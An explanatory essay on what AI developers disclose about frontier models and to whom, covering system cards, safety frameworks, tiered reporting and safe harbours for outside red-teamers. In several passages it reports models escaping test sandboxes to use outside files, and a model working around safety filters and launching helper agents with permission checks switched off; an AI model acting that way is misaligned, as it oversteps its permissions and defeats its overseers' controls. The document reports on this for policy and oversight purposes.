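# What to publish about AI models: public disclosure and independent evaluation

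## What can be disclosed about an AI model, and to whom

Public disclosure of an AI model means making information about it available to anyone, rather than sharing it in confidence with chosen recipients. Independent evaluation means testing or review by people who do not work for the model's developer (the company that trains it) and who control their own conclusions. Most of the debate about both concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one, and outsiders can learn some things about it only from its developer, such as what text it was trained on, how it behaved in early tests, and whether it ever escaped its test environment.

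Outsiders want this information for different reasons. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which launched an index that scores companies on 100 points of disclosure, argues that businesses need to know whether they can safely build on another company's model, academics need to understand what they are studying, legislators need facts to frame sensible rules, and consumers need to know a model's limits and where to turn if it harms them. These groups do not all need the same facts or level of detail, so it helps to consider the kinds of information separately from the people who might receive them.

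### The kinds of information

The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make a model work. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to drop its safety behaviour. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's. The architecture is the design of the network that uses the weights, including how many layers of computation it has.

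Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, the developer Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and named the web archive Common Crawl as a source. It described the private datasets obtained from third parties only as covering "diverse domains and content types". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that companies may guard the figure for computing power, the amount of arithmetic that training took, because competitors could infer costs and likely performance from it.

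Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safety tests measure what it does when it should hold back. For example, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.2 look for 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities, and it found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). To test safety, Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

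Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic publishes a statement of values for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. A system prompt is a shorter set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything, and it can change results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on the company's website improved the handling of harmful requests.

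Safeguards are barriers that a developer puts around a model to stop misuse. Fable 5.2, for instance, has automatic filters that block requests to write software exploits and pass them to an older model. Security measures protect the model from theft and sabotage. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, grades these measures on five levels, and the level at which a company operates is one example of a security fact.

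The last category is events, which include incidents and use inside the company. An incident is something that went wrong. The Fable and Mythos system card describes one in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Internal use is easier to overlook because it happens before most people have heard of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment (in which employees use a model for practical work), and external deployment to everyone else. Problems can surface during internal deployment, as when Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off.

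### The audiences

A developer cannot publish information about an AI model to journalists and academics without also making it available to criminals and foreign intelligence services.

Customers mostly read the same disclosures as the public, though some get a different product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

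Vetted evaluators are outside organisations with non-public access under an agreement. Well-known examples are METR and Apollo Research, non-governmental groups that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. Their advantage over the public comes less from documents than from access to the model itself, which they can test before release, sometimes in several versions. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with its harmlessness training, without it, or both.

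Officials are the regulators, government testing bodies and security agencies that receive information in confidence. The testing bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by November 2026). UK AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, so officials and evaluators differ more in status than in the work they do.

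An AI company can tell rival developers how to break its model without telling its customers. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws in models and ways to get past their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, and each may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes.

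### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the standard documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it, and the team, most of whom worked at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019. Companies were then selling models for hiring, policing and medicine with hardly any record of how well they worked, or for whom. The paper's leading example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face and then helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

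As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or the cameras that might affect results), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The most important part was performance broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex together, because an average can hide a failure in one group. They included completed examples for two programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They took the idea of stating unsuitable uses from the warning labels on food and toys.

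"Model Cards for Model Reporting" did not require developers to "reveal proprietary training techniques" in the details section, and it accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in practice. The cards were also meant to help people harmed by a model seek redress, but a later review of the format, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), recorded a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

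A page or two is enough to document a smile detector, because it has one job. A frontier model has no such limit. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the intended uses that Google listed for that model as everything that benefits from more intelligence. A developer that cannot say what a model is for has to find out what it could do, including for people who would misuse it. The product people use also includes safeguards as well as weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a test result means little until Anthropic states which of the two it tested.

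The system card grew out of both problems. It is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it covers the product as people use it. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023, but, as the Stanford researchers complained, declined to disclose most other things about that model. Cards have since become very long. Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with about 27 on whether the model might have a welfare of its own and one on training data and method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on internal deployment and on the tests that UK AISI and Apollo Research carried out, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a change log. Google keeps the two forms separate, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon. The terms are used loosely,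 and Anthropic sometimes labels the link to its system cards "Model Card".

A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. The system card then records where a given model falls under the framework. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a lower threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

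A risk report argues, with evidence, that the danger from a developer's models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes its case about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the claim that fails. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also covers some unreleased models, and Anthropic removed passages from the public version. System cards can rely on the report's findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the August finding that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. The company had earlier called that risk very low, and it attributed the change to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

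The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident report" to mean a formal notice to a designated authority that a serious event has happened. Defined criteria trigger the report, a law or order usually requires it, and information goes only from the reporter to the authority. The forum distinguishes these reports from voluntary sharing because companies may share less if a voluntary warning could become a legal filing. Developers also publish accounts of incidents for general readers, and they choose what to include.

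The table shows usual practice in late 2026 among leading developers that keep their weights private. Practices differ between companies, and some of the entries for officials depend on where a developer does business.

| Kind of information | Public | Customers | Vetted evaluators | Officials | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Use of the model, without the file | Use of the model, without the file | Use of the model, without the file | No |
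| Design | Very little | Very little | Very little | Some, where a law asks | No |
| Training data | Broad summary | As public | Seldom more | More, where a law asks | No |
| Computing power | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom | Where a law asks | No |
| Capability test results | Many scores | As public | Own results before release | Own results before release | Dangerous capabilities |
| Safety test results | Many scores, some only in summary | As public | Own results before release | Own results before release | Some findings |
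| Safeguards | General types | Also what the filters block and how to apply for looser ones | Sometimes a model without them | Sometimes a model without them | Ways of defeating them |
| Security measures | General assurances | Sometimes audit documents | Seldom more | Some detail in confidence | Threats and attack methods |
| Intended behaviour and system prompts | Behaviour documents, sometimes prompts | As public | As public | As public | As public |
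| Incidents | Those the developer chooses to describe | Those that affect them | Those in their own tests | Serious ones, where a law asks | Related flaws and threats |
| Use inside the company | Outline in a system card or risk report | As public | Sometimes more | Risk summaries, where a law asks | No |

The public learns far more about how a model performs than about how its developer made it. This is nearly the reverse of academic custom, in which a paper describes a method so that others can repeat it.

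### Commitment VII

The closest thing to an agreed rule on who should learn what is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government and the Republic of Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had accepted these voluntary commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists further signatories by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, and Commitment VII covers how open it must be about carrying the framework out.

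Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy database, companies will "provide public transparency" on how they assess risks, set thresholds, choose safeguards and assign responsibility. They may withhold information where publishing it would "increase risk" or reveal "sensitive commercial information" to an extent that outweighs the benefit to society. Even then, the commitment expects them to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, a fuller account "as appropriate".

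Both exceptions have older names, information hazard and trade secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term information hazard for a risk that arises because true information becomes known. Describing a weak spot in a data centre's defences creates such a risk, as does explaining how to get past a model's filters. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing it permanently ends that protection, but telling a regulator in confidence normally does not. This is partly why companies can be asked under the commitment to tell regulators what they are excused from publishing. "Sensitive commercial information" is a broader term. Belfield mentions release dates and cost structures, which a company may want to hide whether or not a court would call them trade secrets.

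Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who has examined what companies could disclose even before training starts, shows how the rule might work for security. A company could state publicly whether it considers its protection good enough to meet its commitments, and support that claim to its government by disclosing which RAND security level it has reached and what steps it has taken.

The wording leaves important points unclear. It is unclear whether even a small increase in risk justifies withholding information, or only one that outweighs the benefit of publishing, because the proportionality test may apply only to commercial information. The text does not define a trusted actor beyond mentioning governments and the bodies they appoint. It also lets the company that holds the information weigh the benefit of publishing against the harm, although the company has an interest in the result. Commitment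 VIII asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part.

So a developer, a regulator and a campaigner could all endorse Commitment VII and still want very different things from it. Some think developers should publish by default and justify every omission. Others would give officials and vetted evaluators much more than the public, because they think the most useful details are often the most dangerous to publish. A third group would let developers decide what to publish, because they think developers know best what harm a disclosure would do.

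## The case for publishing by default

On this view, information about a frontier model should be public unless someone can name a specific harm that publishing it would cause. Commitment VII starts from a similar presumption but lets each company decide for itself when an exception applies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for publishing by default. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked a group of academics and policy researchers how the state should approach the technology. They concluded that policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency". They argued that citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and that governments have limited resources to look for it.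 They wrote "often" because they accepted that a government agency or a certified auditor might sometimes be the right recipient.

### Shared facts for public decisions

Weeks after the veto, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047 made a joint case for transparency in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They noted that the most advanced research increasingly happens inside a few companies, which rarely publish it. Each of those companies has said that AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation, but people cannot deliberate about systems they have never heard of. They might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. Opponents of regulation have as much reason to fear the first mistake as supporters have to fear the second, which helps explain why the two could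 agree.

They also considered a future in which only AI companies and the upper levels of the US government know about the most powerful systems, and called that imbalance of power inconsistent with a republican form of government. Briefing officials in confidence would not correct the imbalance, since those officials would be among the few who know.

They made four proposals, which could become law or remain voluntary:

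- When a developer first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, it tells the public that this has happened, without explaining how. A government institute could make the announcement and leave out the company's name.
- Developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users can tell a fault from intended behaviour.
- Developers publish their safety cases (their arguments that a model will behave as intended, or at least will not cause a catastrophe), with redactions where needed. No regulator would have to approve these. Scientists would read them and point out mistakes.
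- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 comes close to a public safety case. The proposal on new capabilities would be harder to put into practice, because what counts as major depends on the developer's own safety plan, and a company with a vague plan would have little to announce.

Bommasani and colleagues support the argument with the history of energy policy. Energy companies did not fully share with lawmakers or the public what they knew about the climate, and outside assessment could have given decision-makers better evidence. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers are often unsure what their own models can do. A duty to disclose would not reveal facts that the developer has not discovered.

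### More testers than a company can hire

Bommasani and colleagues accept this limit, so they tie disclosure to third-party assessment, done by people who have no contract with the developer. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models, far more than any company employs or hires for this work. They come from more countries, professions and backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial reason to be lenient with the developer.

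*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers found in models already on the market, which gives the argument some support. Some involved languages with little training data, which a team working mostly in English could easily miss. Others let a customer remove a model's safety behaviour through the developer's own retraining service. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so publishing a finding can also warn developers whom the finder never contacted.

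Outsiders work better when they know what the developer has already tried, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, argued in its comments on the draft California report. A developer that publishes only a verdict such as "low" or "medium" risk gives other scientists almost nothing to work with. CDT asked for enough detail that independent experts could "analyze, critique, and replicate" the tests, because the science is so young that even tests done in good faith are often flawed.

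Having many testers helps more with some flaws than with others. Thousands of people with ordinary accounts can find biased answers, dangerous advice and ways past a filter, but they cannot test a model before its release. Longpre and colleagues also listed what rigorous research needs but ordinary accounts rarely provide, including the version of the model before safety training and a copy that stays the same throughout a study. Without these, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. CDT pointed out that the California draft left out third-party assessments before release, and urged the group to encourage them. For the most dangerous capabilities, a small team with deep access may well learn more than a large crowd without it.

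### Claims that others can contradict

When a developer publishes a claim, anyone with contrary evidence can object. CDT gives an example from March 2025, when the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o3-mini model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and got a substantially different result from the one OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had instead sent its figure to a regulator in confidence, Epoch would have had nothing to compare with its own result.

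The regulator could check a confidential claim by rerunning the test, if it had the staff and the access. But other people who might have spotted an error, such as a rival's engineers or a customer with odd results, would never know there was a claim to check.

### Deciding what is worth publishing

Publication is also supposed to help people choose between companies. Bommasani and colleagues expect that when companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that falls short will stand out, and developers will compete to be safer. This requires disclosures that people can compare, but CDT pointed out that developers use different methods to test for the same danger, and that the many small updates between major releases often have no system card. It suggested that developers publish reports at regular intervals as well as at each major release.

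Longer documents would not necessarily help. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) proposed starting from the decision each reader must make. Investors decide where to put money, so they need to know how AI affects a company's finances. Governments decide what laws to pass and how to enforce them, so they need to know AI's effects on society and the economy. Campaigners want to know who is being harmed. Benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but will mean little to most investors or policymakers.

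Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. Their article draws on Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft on what companies should put in their financial and other public reports. The draft borrows the accounting idea of materiality, under which information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The draft covers whole companies rather than single models. Its suggested questions include who on the board is responsible for AI, what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses such as policing or border control, and what kind of event would lead the company to inform the public. Partnership on AI announced the draft in *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are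 Using AI*, which cited the stock-market listings of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason for investors to want such answers.

Limiting reports to material information partly conflicts with publishing by default. The draft advises companies to leave out whatever is not material, even if a reporting standard asks for it, because unnecessary detail can bury the important facts. A company could therefore omit information that would be harmless to publish because it thinks nobody needs it. That seems reasonable for an annual report, whose readers have fairly predictable questions. It is riskier for a test report, because researchers often cannot predict which detail will reveal a mistake.

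### How far Anthropic goes

Some developers support part of this case. Anthropic has backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice, all of which call for disclosures like those it already makes. In July 2025 it proposed its own rules, explaining its reasons in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) and setting out the terms in *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*.

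Each large developer would have to write a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and serious damage from models acting against the intentions of their developers and users. It would post the framework on its website, publish a system card with every new model or substantial new capability, and certify publicly that it had followed the framework. Start-ups would be exempt, and Anthropic suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to fix them.

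Anthropic wanted a law partly because companies can abandon voluntary disclosure whenever it becomes inconvenient. CDT shared this concern and cited a report that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish reports on its significant new models. Anthropic also argued that the disclosures would give lawmakers evidence on whether they needed stricter rules.

Much of the force of Anthropic's proposal came from its ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about a company's safety framework. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so an employee who sees the company ignore its own framework may have no protection. Under the proposal, a company that ignored its framework and knowingly certified that it had complied would be breaking the law, and existing protections could then apply to an employee who reported it.

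Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. They would have to identify and briefly justify each omission in the public version. Like publishing by default, this makes developers justify what they withhold. But "confidential business information" is a very broad category, and a company could use it without showing that publication would hurt anyone. Nobody outside the company would have checked the justification either.

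In June of the following year, Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that transparency "alone is not sufficient" and asking for independent evaluation as well. It added cyberattacks and automated AI research to the list of dangers and called for a risk report at least every six months. It removed confidential business information from the grounds for redaction but added national security and legal obligations. A member of the public should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything, and an evaluator with the unredacted report would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Developers would also report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, but those reports would be exempt from public-records laws.

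Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill. According to a November note from the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require public safety plans and reports on new models but also override some state laws on risk disclosure. Whether the public would get more information depends on which state laws it overrode.

### Safe harbour for outside testers

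The 2025 proposal included no protection for outsiders who check a developer's claims. Someone who tests a model without permission may be breaking the developer's terms of service. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, judged that few had kept the promise.

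In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour as a remedy. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone for breaking a rule if they meet certain conditions. Security researchers already had some such protection. Many companies promise not to sue hackers who report flaws responsibly, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the AI companies' promises covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins, and generally did not protect a researcher who got a model to produce hate speech to show that it could.

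Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that it plagiarised existing images. Other researchers chose less sensitive topics or shared their findings only with friends. This evidence came from conversations among the group and their colleagues, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was, and it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

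They asked companies for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical commitment to make reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to restore any accounts suspended by mistake. Researchers in turn would test only the systems the rules allow, respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

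An attacker might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answered that the legal protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who steals data or ignores the reporting rules would lose it. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious activity is still happening. To address this, they suggested that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies run a transparent appeals process.

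OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to some safety research after reading an early draft, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. The California report endorsed it in 2025. US law has changed less. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused researchers an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office decided the section does not cover prompts that get past a model's safeguards, new accounts opened after a ban, or ways around rate limits. Researchers could still face claims under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

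The newest step is voluntary. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported in January that HackerOne, which connects organisations with security researchers, had written a standard promise for its customers to adopt. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue, and to waive some restrictive terms, but only for systems they own or control. That same month, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that all five prohibited abusing the platform, which often included breaching safeguards. Researchers' protection therefore still depends largely on whose model they test.

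### The facts the view depends on

Bommasani and colleagues claim that AI companies are so far from the best achievable balance that they could disclose much more while giving up little or no security or commercial advantage. They argue that general facts about a danger are safe to publish, especially when other models have already shown it, and that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors know. Much of the information already exists in internal documents, so preparing it should take fairly little work. If test reports in fact gave attackers or competitors substantial help, publishing by default would need too many exceptions to work as a default.

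The argument that publishing lets more people check developers' claims holds only if outsiders can tell whether an important claim is true from what developers publish and from ordinary access. Outsiders must also have an advantage over vetted evaluators and government testers, who see more but are far fewer. Better official testing would weaken this argument but not the one about democracy, since voters would still be deciding without the facts.

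For disclosure to work, customers, investors and lawmakers also have to act on what they read, or companies have to change because they expect such action. CDT predicts that a developer will hesitate to skip a safety test if it must publicly admit doing so. It also warns of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that create no accountability. Bommasani and colleagues believe that publication helps expose malpractice, but they concede that its effects are diffuse, indirect and often hard to measure.

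## The case for telling officials and vetted evaluators more than the public

The facts that matter most for safety are often the most dangerous or damaging to publish. To judge whether thieves could steal a model's weights, a security agency has to know how the company guards them, but the same information would help a thief. An evaluator can find holes in a filter fastest with its exact settings, but those settings would also help someone trying to get past it. If developers could share information only by publishing it, officials and evaluators would learn only what developers were willing to let criminals know.

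Supporters of this view want tiered disclosure, in which each group gets as much detail as it can use and protect. Everyone would get a summary, and a few trusted recipients would get the rest. Their strongest argument is that this would increase disclosure overall, because the confidential tier would hold facts that no company would publish.

### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out three tiers of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help someone cause a biological disaster. The public tier includes the question the test addressed, the general method, the models tested, the main results, the study's limitations and a sample test question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. The second tier, for "trusted networks" of government agencies, other developers and selected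 researchers, adds complete threat models (accounts of how an attacker could cause harm) and the techniques testers used to get a model's best performance. The private tier covers a model's specific weaknesses, its training data and private datasets, and is only for people who need this information to make a decision. A weakness can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

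Under this scheme, information reaches a wider tier only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. In cases of doubt it therefore stays restricted, whereas a policy of publishing by default would release it. How widely a detail is shared can also depend on the test result. For example, developers should normally name the model they tested, but not if the test shows that an unreleased model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

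The public may learn least about a model when tests find a dangerous capability. A company that finds none can explain how it looked, while one that does may publish little more than an overall risk level. There is a good safety reason to withhold the details, but readers of a thin report cannot tell whether the company found a real danger, tested carelessly or just prefers to keep its work private.

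Secrecy also means that fewer people can improve the tests. This matters more because developers sometimes test under significant time pressure, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the techniques for getting the most out of a model, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put those techniques in the second tier.

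### What confidentiality could gain

One claimed benefit of confidential disclosure is that companies will be more candid. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that a company's own staff use for sensitive work, such as writing training code. It recommends publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties. One item it lists for disclosure is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. A low figure would embarrass a company, and pressure to publish it might discourage the company from examining its own practices closely. The company has less reason to be defensive if reviewers promise confidentiality.

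Charnock and colleagues cited earlier work for this claim and did not test it. They also conceded that confidentiality protects a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. Confidentiality would therefore give a company little reason to be franker if it fears the regulator more than bad publicity.

There is better evidence that private access helps developers fix weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues described how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their filters. The government testers found ways past them, including some that worked for almost any harmful request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

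The information an evaluator needs depends on the test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of access ranging from a list of the safeguards in place to the filters' thresholds and weights and the data used in safety training. More detailed information allows more precise tests, but a leak could help attackers undermine those safeguards.

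Officials could also prepare before a release. Belfield points out that, until recently, a government might first hear about a powerful new model from a company's blog post, and could then overreact. With earlier notice, testing bodies could reserve staff, cybersecurity agencies could plan their defences and police could prepare for criminal misuse. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models to the US government for voluntary review. But Belfield's list of those who would benefit from notice also includes schools, universities and job retraining services. Nobody can brief all of them in confidence, so the benefit of early notice is partly a reason to publish.

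### Who would report what to whom

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, designed a whole reporting system along these lines. The group came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. They sorted what a developer knows into categories and gave each its own recipients:

- **Development and deployment.** This covers the architecture, computing power, data and training methods of current and planned models, and what people use the models for. Only government receives it.
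- **Risks and harms.** This covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses. Government, the other developers in the scheme and independent experts receive it.
- **Mitigations.** This covers safeguards, security standards and the screening of staff and customers, including cases where a company's procedures failed or it never adopted them. The recipients are the same as for risks and harms.

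The general public is not among the recipients, although the scheme would sit alongside the system cards that companies already publish.

The boundary mostly follows commercial sensitivity. In the scheme's cybersecurity examples, a rival would receive complete reports on thefts of model weights and evidence that a model can write malware, but would not learn which data centres trained the model. The biology examples show that this boundary is hard to draw. Only the government receives a full list of the biology data used in training, but rivals and experts also learn of the decision to leave out papers on dangerous biology, and from that they can guess a good deal about what the company kept. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that the categories overlap and did not propose a precise dividing line.

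Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give each company a reason to join and prevent free-riding. Government recipients would need to be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, have the power to act on them and be independent enough to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues called this combination a new "muscle" for governments and suggested sending cyber and biological information to the agencies that specialise in each.

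Companies would still have reasons to leave things out, because a report could give away intellectual property, damage a company's reputation or become evidence in a lawsuit. In a voluntary version of the scheme, other developers and outside experts would see some reports without the company's name, while government would know who had sent them. Companies would also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. But the industry is so small that readers could often guess the company from the tests it ran.

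If the law required reporting, Kolt and colleagues would add a liability safe harbour. Unlike the one Longpre's group wanted for outside researchers, it would protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part, so reporting a near miss would not give a plaintiff a case against them. Regulators could also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by the regulators would help to catch it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on estimating AI risks, records similar support for legal protection, on the grounds that companies otherwise have strong reasons to suppress early warnings.

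A safe harbour law would have to protect the report but not the underlying conduct, or a careless company could escape liability by reporting itself. A duty to disclose safety tests may also deter some developers from testing rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues recognised. Penalties for false reports would not solve this problem, because a company that never ran a test can truthfully say so. A regulator would also need to require certain tests.

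### Belfield's eight items

Belfield assessed eight kinds of information that a company already has before it trains a frontier model. He is more favourable to publishing them than Kolt and colleagues are in their scheme.

| Information | Verdict | Reason to publish | Reason to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dates | Left open | Public services and testers can prepare | Rivals could change their own release plans |
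| Computing power | Left open | Indicates likely capability and energy use | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Training data | Left open | Shows some risks, such as those from biological sequence data | Good data gives a company an advantage |
| Expected capability | Left open | Lets people prepare and hold the company to its forecast | Reveals likely performance and costs |
| Monitoring during training | Share, but with care over what it reveals | Reassures people that the company is watching for surprises | Could point to cyber vulnerabilities |
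| Data centre's location, owner, energy source and capacity | Left open, but reserve whatever would raise risk | Shows who is responsible and likely emissions | Could help attackers choose a target |
| Security measures | Publish only what is needed to affirm that they are sufficient | Spreads high standards | Reveals weaknesses to attackers |
| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Publish | Shows whether the testing is serious | Very little |

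For the items he left open, Belfield said only that companies must weigh the commercial cost against the benefit to society. He did not say whose judgment should prevail when a company and its critics weigh them differently, which is where most disputes would arise.

Several disclosures are more useful together than apart. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and amount of data used to train it. If a company reports an enormous training run but forecasts only a modest model, readers can see that the figures do not fit and ask why. If only officials saw the computing power and data figures, the public would lose one of its few ways to test the forecast.

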